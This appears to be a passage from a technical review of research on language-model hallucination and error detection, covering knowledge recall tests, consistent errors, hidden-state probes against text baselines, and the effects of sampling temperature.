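The models in those experiments are small. Calderon and colleagues, working at Google Research, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest available at the time. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions each:

1. Two questions test whether the model has stored the fact. One asks it to continue the original passage from just before the answer, and the other puts a direct question after the same passage.
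2. Four questions test whether it can recall the fact without the passage. Two ask in the direction of the original text and two in reverse, each with two wordings.
3. Four multiple-choice questions test whether it can recognize the answer.

The researchers sampled eight responses to each question at temperature 1. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable responses were correct, so passing roughly means having a success rate above 0.5. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either storage question, but as known only if it passed all four recall questions.

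GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. Smaller models had stored fewer facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 lacked 85% of them, and the 27-billion-parameter version lacked 23%. Most detector experiments use models with 27 billion parameters or fewer, so ignorance probably explains a larger share of the errors in those experiments than of the strongest models' errors.

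Rarity reduced recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Among stored facts, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. GPT-5 also recalled fewer stored facts when asked in reverse (74%) than in the original direction (82.9%). On multiple-choice questions, however, no model did worse in the reverse direction, which suggests that the models could recognize links they failed to produce.

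The two definitions make the gap look larger than a single question would. A model that passes one storage question and three recall questions still counts as failing to recall the fact. The passage before the answer, typically about 100 words, may also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to choose facts that could not be guessed from it.

The effect of reasoning is stronger evidence that the models had stored the facts. In models trained to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, and only 5% to 20% of those that were not stored. The models also gave correct answers more consistently when they reasoned, so the improvement did not come from more varied guesses. Some of the difference could still come from working out the answer from related facts, which a model is more likely to have if it has stored the fact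 itself.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that this also explains some of the "hidden knowledge" that Gekhman and colleagues measured by ranking pairs of answers. A better prompt may elicit a fact that seems accessible only through hidden states. But reasoning on every question takes a lot of compute, and Calderon and Yona (2026) write in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Google's summary of the research, that it remains unclear when a model should reason.

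### Facts a model can state but does not apply

Hu and colleagues built 2,925 questions to test whether models use facts they can state. Each question describes a scientist in a way that fits two similar people, then adds one fact that rules out one of them. The model sees only the two names and the description. The researchers separately asked the model about the deciding fact for each scientist, without giving it web search or other tools.

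| Model and setting | Errors | Questions with both facts right | Errors when both facts right | Errors otherwise | Share of errors with both facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 39.7% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 28.9% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 34.5% | 57.6% |
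| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 3.1% | 97.7% | 2.6% | 27.3% | 80.4% |

With low reasoning effort, 60.66% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors occurred on questions where it had answered both underlying questions correctly. It answered both correctly for 76.3% of all questions, so about 76% of its errors would fall in that group if answering both correctly made no difference. Its error rate was 19.0% in that group and 39.7% on the other questions. The share in the last column can also be high simply because a model answers nearly all the underlying questions correctly, as Gemini does.

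The 19.0% figure is therefore the better measure of unused knowledge, though it may be too high, since some correct answers to the underlying questions could have been guesses. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, Claude's error rate fell to 0.17%, so it could compare the two people once it had the facts. More reasoning reduced errors to 2.6% among questions where Claude had both facts right.

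Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors come from a link between a person and a particular award, institution or field. Fame doesn't explain them, because every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two.

They found similar failures in a set of 500 questions about everyday choices. In one, a mechanic needs to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the model advises walking to the ramp without the tractor. Each question contained the information needed to choose correctly, but Claude got 16.2% of them wrong, GPT 8.8%, Gemini 3.6% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

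Common detectors had trouble with the scientist questions. On questions where Llama 3.1 8B could state both facts, three detectors that use hidden states had AUROCs between 0.573 and 0.730, and three based on uncertainty had AUROCs between 0.518 and 0.593. *When the Wrong Key Wins* reached 0.910 on these questions. Its method removes the phrase in the prompt that most affects the model's preference between the two candidates, then measures how the remaining phrases affect that preference.

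In one of the paper's examples, the model must decide whether a musician on the Warner Bros. label who was not associated with the All-Stars is Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. It wrongly chose Clapton. If the label's name caused the error, removing it should let the detail about the All-Stars shift the model's preference to Stewart. After a correct answer, removing the deciding phrase usually leaves the model undecided. The method works less well when the model lacks the facts, with an AUROC of 0.794 on the full set of scientist questions.

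### Errors that a model repeats in every sample

Tan and colleagues define a consistent error by the answers alone. The model's answer at temperature zero must be wrong, and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 must all have the same meaning. An error is inconsistent if at least one sample differs in meaning.

Larger models make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of their errors are consistent, meaning they look the same in every sample. On TriviaQA, Llama models made 1,124 consistent errors at 1 billion parameters, 4,831 at 8 billion and 3,819 at 70 billion. Their inconsistent errors fell from 23,560 in the smallest model to 8,165 in the largest, so consistent errors rose from 5% to 32% of the total. For Qwen2.5, the share rose from 7% at 3 billion parameters to 29% at 72 billion.

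Reasoning has a similar effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports tests of two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning using the same weights. Each model answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times. Reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. For the 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the chance rose from 0.379 to 0.509. The increase remained in all nine comparisons that had enough problems with at least two errors in both modes.

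Reasoning also made errors much less common. The share of problems with fewer than half the answers correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. However, disagreement among samples is less likely to reveal the errors that remain.

Agreement cannot flag a consistent error because it measures only whether the answers match. In the City of Culture example, ten answers of York would get the same score as ten answers of Glasgow. A consistent error scores the same as a correct answer that the model repeats every time, and higher than a correct answer that varies. An agreement score computed from the same samples that define the error therefore cannot detect these errors with an AUROC above 0.5.

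Tan and colleagues tested four families of detector on four models and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ, which contains science questions. They compared equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent errors, each set with the same number of correct answers. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROCs.

| Detector | Consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.457–0.633 | 0.648–0.861 |
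| P(True) | 0.529–0.750 | 0.674–0.855 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.363–0.543 | 0.821–0.923 |
| Probe, tested on the other dataset | 0.693–0.787 | 0.855–0.917 |
| Probe, tested on the same dataset | 0.747–0.863 | 0.858–0.957 |
| Probes on two models, tested on the other dataset | 0.787–0.875 | 0.889–0.946 |
| Probes on two models, tested on the same dataset | 0.812–0.933 | 0.893–0.978 |

Semantic entropy has the largest drop, as expected. It occasionally exceeds 0.5 on consistent errors, perhaps because the researchers computed it from 10 samples and defined the errors with 15. The single-model probe also does worse on consistent errors, but remains well above chance and clearly outperforms the other single-model methods.

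Consistent errors can be paired only with correct answers to other questions, so the figures for them concern only the per-question target. These errors are hard to detect partly because the model does not show the uncertainty that often reveals a hard question.

**A second model.** Different models often make different consistent errors. On TriviaQA, between 5% and 14% of the consistent errors that Qwen2.5-7B made were also consistent errors, with the same wrong answer, for each of five other models. On SciQ, the overlap was 13% to 29%. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the question and answer to a second model and trained a separate probe on its hidden states. If s₁ and s₂ are the two probes' scores, the combined score is

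(1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂

where they chose λ, a number between 0 and 1, using validation data.

The second probe raised the AUROC on consistent errors in every comparison. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, adding a probe on Llama 3.1 70B raised it from 0.866 to 0.951, while a probe on Qwen2.5-3B raised it only to 0.871. The larger model may have learned more of the answers, in which case the method relies more on that extra information than on a hidden sign of error in the first model. It also won't help when both models have learned the same false answer.

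Consistency can also mislead in practice. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured whether models apply the same concept consistently across related prompts. In its medical case study, more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had validated, even after controlling for benchmark performance.

### Does "knowledge" depend on the test?

The main objection to this view is that each study defines knowledge by its own test, so the same fact in the same model can be classified differently. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly under every wording. *HACK* would probably find no correct answer and classify the fact as unknown. WikiProfile would also classify it as unknown, because most responses are wrong. A test that accepts a single correct answer to any of 30 paraphrases would classify it as accessible 96% of the time.

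*Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) compared popular methods for judging whether a model knows an answer and found large inconsistencies between them. Individual methods were also inconsistent when the researchers made slight changes to the input that should not have affected what the model knew.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, accept that the classification depends on the test. Their test is permissive. They reworded each question 30 ways, varied the instructions and sampling settings, and called a fact accessible if any version produced a correct answer. Adding more versions can turn an inaccessible fact into an accessible one but never the reverse, so their count of inaccessible facts is an upper limit. Some accessible facts may be lucky guesses. For the median accessible question, Gemma answered only 17% of paraphrases correctly and Llama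 only 13%.

One reply is that the classifications are fairly stable within a given kind of test. Kim and colleagues found that about ten paraphrases were enough for good agreement with the results from all 30 (around 0.8, corrected for chance). When Simhi, Herzig and colleagues varied the temperature, number of samples, answer length and examples in their test, the classifications agreed 92% to 94% of the time on average. Removing the examples gave the lowest agreement, about 80%.

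Stability alone doesn't show that a test measures knowledge, since a bad test can give the same result every time. Better evidence is that the classifications predict which remedies work. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing errors and found that those for reducing errors worked far better on accessible facts. The results for reasoning in WikiProfile and for internal interventions in *HACK* follow the same pattern.

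This is good evidence that a model can recall some facts under one prompt that it gets wrong under another. It is weaker evidence for a sharp line between knowledge and ignorance, because a question the model sometimes answers correctly is easier to fix, whatever the reason for its errors. A stricter experiment would take questions with the same low success rate under the original prompt, divide them by whether the model can complete the source passage, and test whether the remedy still works mainly on questions whose passage it can complete.

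## Where in an answer the signal appears, and what hidden states add to the text

Experiments can help determine whether detectors mainly read the question or also read the answer. They can measure how much of an answer the model has to write before a detector can read anything specific to that answer, and whether hidden states improve error prediction when the detector already has the text and the token probabilities.

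### Difficulty early, correctness late

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* measured when the signal appears using token certainty, how strongly the model favours its top candidates for the next token. Certainty scores need no training, so the researchers could average them over any stretch of a response and test what that stretch predicted. They used two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, two from Google's Gemma 4 family and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Each model gave 512 answers to each of 198 graduate-level science questions and 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students.

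The main certainty score is the logit gap, the difference between the log probabilities of the most probable token and the twentieth most probable. If the top token has a probability of 0.9 and the twentieth has 0.00001, the gap is 11.4. The other three scores are the log probability of the top token, the negated average log probability of the top twenty tokens, and an entropy-based measure.

The table shows what the logit gap predicts at the beginning and end of a response. The concordance index again measures how well average scores rank questions by success rate.

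| Model | Concordance, first 1,000 tokens | Concordance, last 1,000 tokens | Within-question AUROC, first 1,000 | Within-question AUROC, last 1,000 | Within-question AUROC, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.709 | 0.774 | 0.505 | 0.683 | 0.674 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.728 | 0.769 | 0.502 | 0.652 | 0.647 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.721 | 0.748 | 0.489 | 0.675 | 0.656 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.753 | 0.701 | 0.514 | 0.533 | 0.568 |
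| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.701 | 0.664 | 0.491 | 0.584 | 0.529 |
| Average | 0.723 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.626 | 0.615 |

Certainty over the first 1,000 tokens, roughly a tenth of an average response, predicts the model's success rate on a question almost as well as certainty over the whole response, which has a concordance index of 0.740. But it doesn't help at all in predicting which attempts at the same question will succeed. The last 1,000 tokens predict the success rate about as well as the first 1,000, so only the information about whether an attempt is correct is concentrated near the end.

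Using the last 1,000 tokens beat using the whole response by only 0.011 on average, and in only 9 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. The entropy measure gained more, rising from 0.532 to 0.589 and improving in 14 of the 15. Among windows defined as a share of the response, the last 5% did best, with an average within-question AUROC of 0.651 for the logit gap.

The improvement near the end remained when the researchers removed the stated answer's tokens from the last 1,000, so the answer alone does not explain it. The within-question AUROC was 0.628 without those tokens and 0.626 with them. The researchers also divided the summary that follows the model's reasoning into quarters, and the AUROC rose from 0.537 in the first quarter to 0.621 in the last. A summary's content changes from beginning to end, so this comparison can't separate the effect of position from that of content.

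Certainty also depends on the kind of text. Digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation score higher than words, and the later pieces of a word score higher than its first piece. A response could therefore score higher just because it contains more formulas. Giving four kinds of token equal weight changed the within-question AUROC by at most 0.023 for any model, so differences between kinds of token explain little of certainty's weakness within questions.

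A study of failed reasoning suggests why correctness becomes detectable so late. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) took wrong attempts by two Qwen3 models at hard mathematics problems and sampled new continuations from many points along each attempt. Some attempts remained recoverable until a particular step, after which at most about a tenth of continuations reached the right answer. That step came at a median of 70% of the way through the attempt for the 4-billion-parameter model and 75% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Because these attempts could still have succeeded before that step, their early tokens could not have settled the outcome.

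Token certainty is a narrow measure, and hidden states might contain early information that it misses. In the first 512 tokens of mathematical reasoning, Bulut found that hidden states contained almost no information about which answers to the same question were correct, and even their information about the question's difficulty faded. The certainty scores may have kept their information about difficulty because they average over all the tokens so far, whereas he used the hidden state at the latest token.

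### Early certainty for sampling, late certainty for voting

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* used this timing to build a form of majority voting that uses less compute. The method samples complete responses to a question until 32 of them have a logit gap above a threshold in their first 1,000 tokens, or until it has drawn 256 responses. Questions that produce confident openings therefore get fewer samples than harder ones. The researchers set one threshold for each model using a separate mathematics competition.

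The method then takes a weighted vote over all the sampled responses. It ranks them by their certainty over the last 500 tokens and uses each response's rank as its weight, so the least certain response counts once, the next counts twice, and so on. It selects the answer with the largest total.

| Sampling | Plain majority vote | Vote weighted by late certainty | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
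| Always 256 responses | 78.71% | 79.71% | 100% |
| Number set by early certainty | 78.44% | 79.54% | 17.6% |

The full method raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54% compared with a plain vote over 256 responses, while using 17.6% as many tokens. The per-question information reduced the token count but lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a point, and the per-sample information raised accuracy by about one point under either sampling rule. With the reduced sampling, weighting votes by certainty over the whole response reached 79.13%, so focusing on the end of the response added about 0.4 points. For the larger Gemma model, using the whole response worked better.

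A one-point gain from voting is a poor guide to how well a score ranks answers. Suppose four of five responses give the same wrong answer with a certainty of 1, and the fifth gives the right answer with a certainty of 2. The score ranks the right answer above every wrong one, but the wrong answer wins the certainty-weighted vote 4 to 2.

### A probe that reads 48 tokens

Kirin looked for early information directly in hidden states. Earlier versions of the work tested a probe on everything before the line that states the final answer, and wrongly described the results as predictions made before the answer. An audit found that in 56% of the readable answers to 510 logic questions, the model had already stated the correct conclusion in its reasoning, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one.

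The November 2026 version cuts each answer after 48 tokens and excludes answers that have already stated a conclusion by then. Kirin chose the longest cut at which at least 75% of training answers had not yet stated a conclusion, without looking at the correctness labels. The questions are short logic puzzles in which the model has to label a statement "true", "false" or "unknown" on the basis of some listed facts and rules. Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, answered each question four times at temperature 0.7.

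Across 412 answers (45 of them wrong) to 165 questions, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. Kirin then tried two simple facts about the question, the number of reasoning steps the proof needs and the length of the prompt, which reached an AUROC of 0.686 without any information from the model.

The second set of 1,164 questions used only the longer proofs, and Kirin fixed the analysis before generating the data. The baseline combined token confidence with six facts about each question, including which option was correct, which would be unknown for a new question. The baseline reached 0.681, the probe 0.683 and the two together 0.734. The confidence interval for the increase, −0.006 to +0.109, just includes zero, but this depends on an arbitrary choice of how to break ties when dividing the questions for cross-validation. The interval excluded zero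 in 16 of 31 random tie-breaks.

Kirin also added the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt to the baseline, which is the stricter control for difficulty. This raised the baseline to 0.709, and the first 48 tokens of reasoning still added 0.049, with an interval of 0.008 to 0.089. The detector could therefore get something from those tokens that it could not read in the same way at the end of the prompt. This could be information about the particular attempt or a clearer signal of difficulty.

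Comparing correct and wrong answers to the same question can separate a signal about the answer from a signal about the question. In this comparison, the probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, with an interval of 64% to 83%. Using token confidence and the facts about the question gave 52%. When Kirin scored every answer with a probe that had not been trained on its question, the figure was 71% over 237 pairs, and 68% over 209 pairs on the first set. The probe therefore predicted something about the particular attempt that neither the question nor early token confidence provided.

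### Hurried answers

Much of what the probe predicted could also be predicted from the text alone. Kirin gave the prompt and the same 48 tokens to classifiers that had no access to Ouro's hidden states, including two language models fine-tuned for the task, DeBERTa-v3-large and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Score on the second set | Pooled AUROC | Same-question pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Ouro's hidden states | 0.683 | 74% |
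| DeBERTa reading the text | 0.701 | 72% |
| Qwen reading the text | 0.651 | 62% |
| Token confidence and question facts | 0.681 | 52% |

A much simpler classifier, based only on the frequencies of words and short character sequences, ranked 75% of the pairs correctly. The text readers were less consistent on the first set. When Kirin graded each answer by its first conclusion instead of its last, DeBERTa's pooled AUROC on that set fell from 0.770 to 0.523, while the probe's rose slightly to 0.777. Hidden states may therefore be more dependable than text, even where a text reader can match them.

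The probe and the text readers seem to have picked up on how soon an attempt would state its final answer. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the correct attempt stated its final answer later than the incorrect one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the pairs in which the correct attempt finished first. It mostly identified attempts that would soon give a wrong answer. Similarly, the few mathematics problems on which Bulut's early probe worked included some with unusually short failed attempts. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result.

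If hurrying explains the early signal, the signal should be absent where right and wrong attempts take equally long. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the timing of the final answer barely distinguished right attempts from wrong ones, and the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, with an interval of 45% to 61%. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't settle the question, because the interval includes both chance and a modest effect. A test on a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, was also inconclusive, at 57% of 102 pairs. Most of the openings that Kirin read from that model were invented additions to the list of options rather than reasoning.

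These results agree with the certainty measurements more than they first appear to. In both studies, token probabilities early in a response ranked answers to the same question at or near chance. The words and hidden states did better in Kirin's logic task because some failures began in a recognizable style. Nobody has found an equally strong early signal across mathematics problems in general.

Another of Kirin's tests shows that the early hidden states reflect the question more than the particular attempt. He trained a probe to predict, after 48 tokens, which of the three options an attempt would end with, and applied it to 155 attempts that ended with a wrong one. It predicted the correct option for 70% of them and the option actually given for 17%. When two attempts at the same question ended differently, the probe's predictions followed each attempt's own option 54% of the time, which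 is indistinguishable from chance. The wording of the question could explain part of this pattern, since the probe's input also included the prompt.

### What it means for hidden states to add something

Subhnil and colleagues point out that the text a model has processed fully determines its hidden states. Strictly, then, the hidden states contain no information beyond what is already in the text and the model's weights. When hidden states improve a detector, they do so by making some of that information easier to extract than it was for the rest of the detector. The size of the improvement therefore depends on how good the rest of the detector is.

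Li and colleagues built an unusually strong comparison for this purpose. Their baseline combines five kinds of information:

- the answer itself, such as the option letter the model chose
- surface features, such as length and format
- the wording of the answer
- token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples, plus the model's stated confidence where available
- the wording of the question

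The researchers trained a separate logistic regression on each kind of feature, then another to combine the five scores. The detector with hidden states uses the same five scores plus a sixth from a probe, so any difference between the two detectors comes from the probe. The researchers fixed the samples, the data split and the rules for interpreting the results before they looked at the labels.

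The study tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to supply its identifier from a public catalogue. A response counted as wrong if it included an identifier that doesn't exist. A real identifier for the wrong technique counted as correct, so the task measured fabrication rather than general accuracy. The other task was a multiple-choice exam.

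The last column of the table divides the gain by the distance between the baseline and a perfect AUROC of 1. The multiple-choice baselines include the model's full response.

| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain | Gain as a share of the remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 14% |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 | 14% |
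| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 | 17% |

Hidden states alone did much better on the identifier task than on the exam, but adding them to the baseline helped far less on the identifier task because the baseline was already close to the maximum score. For Qwen, it had reached 0.989, so even a perfect detector could have added only 0.011. As a fraction of the possible improvement, the gains on the two tasks are almost the same.

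The ceiling comes from how the task defines an error. An identifier either exists or doesn't, and the models repeatedly produced the same ones, so a classifier could memorize which were fabricated. A score based only on the identifiers in Qwen's response reached 0.983. When Li and colleagues turned each identifier into a short statement that it exists and trained the probe on that statement's hidden states, the probe alone reached 0.978. Its contribution rose to 0.004, or 39% of the remaining room for improvement. The small gains on this task are weak evidence of how much information the hidden states contain.

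A study can also overstate the benefit of hidden states by comparing its probe only with a weak baseline. Without token probabilities and agreement among samples, Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell from 0.820 to 0.568. The gain from hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257, even though the complete detector got slightly worse, falling from 0.849 to 0.825.

None of this shows whether the probe contributed information about the question or about the answer. The exam analysis has one graded answer per question, so it cannot compare answers to the same question. Controlling for agreement among samples removes some of the effect of difficulty, but the hidden state could easily contain more information about difficulty. The identifier task has six responses to each prompt, and Qwen fabricated at least once on 345 of its 1,508 prompts. Li and colleagues could therefore have compared responses to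 the same prompt, but their AUROCs pool all prompts.

### Controls in other recent studies

Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a model's attempt at a mathematics problem was correct, and compared it with a classifier trained on eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models tested, while the text classifier had 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's advantage was statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 difference in AUROC that the researchers had set in advance as their minimum. Both AUROCs pool attempts at different problems, so we can't tell from them whether the probe was better at detecting wrong answers or at detecting problems the model cannot solve.

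Their continuations do allow a finer comparison of wrong attempts, because they show whether the model could still have reached a correct answer at each point. In a capability gap, the model almost never succeeds even from the start of the problem. In a near miss, the attempt stays recoverable to the end but finishes with a wrong answer. The remaining attempts become unrecoverable at one particular step.

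For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe rated about 80% of wrong answers to questions the model could not answer (capability gaps) as more likely right than wrong. The figure was 81% for attempts lost at one step and 47% for near misses. A probe that mainly recognized hard questions should have given capability gaps low scores. Detectors also missed many of the consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied. The probe was well calibrated overall, which is possible despite these misses because most attempts in the data were correct. Some apparent capability gaps came from faulty grading, but correcting the grading did not change the pattern.

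This result counts against the simplest version of the question-reading view, but it doesn't show that the probe was good at judging particular attempts. No single probe was better at finding the step where an attempt became unrecoverable than a rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through the attempt. A probe trained to find that step for the smaller model didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. The labels came from only 4 to 16 continuations at each point, and the stored hidden states sometimes came from an earlier step than intended, so a probe might still beat the rule in a better test.

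*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested what hidden states add to the text of the question. It compared probes trained on the state just before the first token of the answer with four baselines. The simplest baseline used word frequencies, and the one with the most information also used the question's subject and the benchmark author's estimate of its difficulty. On 784 factual questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B was at most three percentage points more accurate than the best baseline, and part of that gain could come from choosing the best of 29 layers.

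On two other sets of trivia questions, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the best baseline by 21 to 25 points, two to six times Qwen's margin on the same questions. Model size does not seem to explain the difference, since moving to Qwen3-4B changed the margin by less than two points. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, while the reports on the other models describe nothing similar. However, about 83% of the margin remained when he left refusals out of the evaluation. How much hidden states add may therefore depend heavily on the model.

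Armstrong and colleagues used a weaker control, the answer's log probability. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.578, compared with 0.693 for a direction in the hidden states. They took the answers from benchmarks, not from the model, and did not test a classifier that read the answers' text. Wrong options in a multiple-choice test can have recognizable wording, which the direction might reflect.

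| Study | What the control uses | Advantage of hidden states | Does the test separate the two targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Question, answer, token probabilities, other samples | 0.002 to 0.004 on identifiers, 0.03 to 0.04 on the exam | No, all results are pooled |
| Subhnil and colleagues | Features of the written reasoning | 0.03 to 0.04 | Not in this comparison, partly in the breakdown of errors |
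| Kazei | Features of the question | Up to 3 points for Qwen3-1.7B on his questions, 21 to 25 for Llama on trivia | No, it tests only the per-question target |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Probability of the answer | 0.115 | No, the answers are not samples from the model |
| Kirin, all answers | Token confidence and question facts | About 0.05, unresolved | No |
| Kirin, same-question pairs | A text reader given the same 48 tokens | None detected on the second set | Yes |

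### After the answer is complete

Kirin's same-question pairs test only the beginning of an answer, where per-sample information is usually weakest. He also trained a probe on complete answers and used it to choose one of four. On 39 mixed questions, the probe chose a correct answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected from random choice. A selector that used only length and format, such as whether the answer had a final line, chose correctly 35 times. Most of these questions had at least one answer without a readable conclusion, and avoiding such answers was often enough to choose a correct one.

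Kirin then resampled until all four answers were readable. The probe was right on 27 of 32 mixed questions and the simple selector on 24, while random choice would have been right on about 21. The probe's advantage over the selector was nine percentage points, with an interval from −6 to +25. A simpler score also roughly matched a probe in the work on code models, which used the model's own confidence, and in the work of Xi and colleagues, which used answer frequency.

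Kirin added the 48-token probe to a baseline that already used the agreement among finished answers, their length and confidence, and facts about the question. The probe made no measurable difference to decisions about which answers to trust, but it did capture something besides agreement. Among 1,855 answers that matched every other readable answer to their question, it still separated the 36 wrong ones from the rest with an AUROC of 0.69. Because the readable answers to each of these questions all agreed, the probe must have been separating questions rather than different answers to the same question.

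## How sampling temperature changes what there is to predict

A model's success rate on a question can change with the sampling temperature, so temperature affects how much of the variation in correctness is between questions and how much is between answers to the same question. A detector can therefore have a higher AUROC at one temperature than at another without being any better at judging answers.

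### The temperature formula

For each possible next token i, the model computes a number zᵢ, called a logit. The software then turns the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T = 1 gives the model's own probabilities. Any other value has the same effect as raising each of those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1, so T = 0.5 squares them and T = 2 takes their square roots before rescaling. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) states that the most probable token's probability approaches 1 as T approaches 0, and that all tokens approach the same probability as T grows.

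The two targets coincide near T = 0, because repeated runs of a question then give the same answer. This is only approximately true of models that run on a provider's servers. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) notes that the outputs of such models can vary between runs even at T = 0, partly because the servers process requests in batches.

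### An example with one-token answers

Two questions each have three possible answers, all one token long. At T = 1, the model gives the correct answer to question A a probability of 0.5 and the two wrong answers 0.3 and 0.2. For question B, it gives the correct answer 0.3 and the wrong answers 0.5 and 0.2. At T = 0.5, the success rate on A is 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.66.

The table assumes a large test set in which half the questions are like A and half are like B. The last column is for a detector that uses each question's exact success rate but no information about the particular answer.

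| Temperature | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Share of variance within questions | Pooled AUROC from success rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 82% | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 96% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 99% | 0.55 |

Raising the temperature brings the two success rates closer together, so a per-question detector has less to predict and a per-sample detector has more.

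Temperature also changes which wrong answers appear. Suppose a detector scores each answer by its probability at T = 1. On question A it always ranks the correct answer first. On question B its within-question AUROC is 0.14 at T = 0.5, 0.29 at T = 1 and 0.39 at T = 2, although each answer's score stays the same. Most wrong answers to B at low temperatures are the popular one, which outscores the correct answer, but as temperature rises, more of them are the unpopular one, which scores below it.

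Real questions are often less evenly balanced. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues sampled at T = 0.5, and under 6% of questions got a mix of right and wrong answers. At most about 7% of the variance would then be within questions, compared with 82% in the example. When one answer is much more likely than the others, a low temperature nearly eliminates the others. If an answer has a probability of 0.95 at T = 1 and there is only one alternative, its probability rises to 0.997 at T = 0.5.

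### Longer answers

In a longer answer, the software applies the temperature to each token separately, which is not the same as applying it to the whole answer. Suppose a model begins with token a 40% of the time and token b 60% of the time. Token a always leads to the correct answer, and token b leads to one of two equally likely wrong answers. The correct answer then has a probability of 0.4, and each wrong answer has a probability of 0.3.

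At T = 0.5, the software squares and rescales the probabilities of the first token, which lowers the chance of starting with a, and so of answering correctly, to 0.31. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the three full answers would instead raise the chance of a correct answer to 0.47. Near T = 0, the model always starts with b, so it never gives the correct answer, even though that answer was the most probable one at T = 1.

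*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a general pattern in which low temperatures favour tokens with several unlikely continuations over tokens with a few likely ones. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, constructs a case in which a low temperature can make the better opening arbitrarily rare.

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, compared eight ways of generating answers, including low-temperature sampling, on six benchmarks. Changing a method's settings almost always made the answers more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. An answer's probability usually helped to predict whether it was correct when they compared answers to different questions, but among answers to the same question, the relationship was often weak and could be positive or negative.

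### Truncation and other settings

Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities.

In the one-token example at T = 1, keeping the top two answers raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.625 on A and from 0.3 to 0.375 on B. A top-p value of 0.4 keeps only the top answer to each question, just as T = 0 does. If the correct answer had been the least probable of the three, keeping the top two would have reduced the success rate to zero, turning a mixed question into one that the model always gets wrong. Temperature alone can't do that above T = 0, because every token keeps a nonzero probability.

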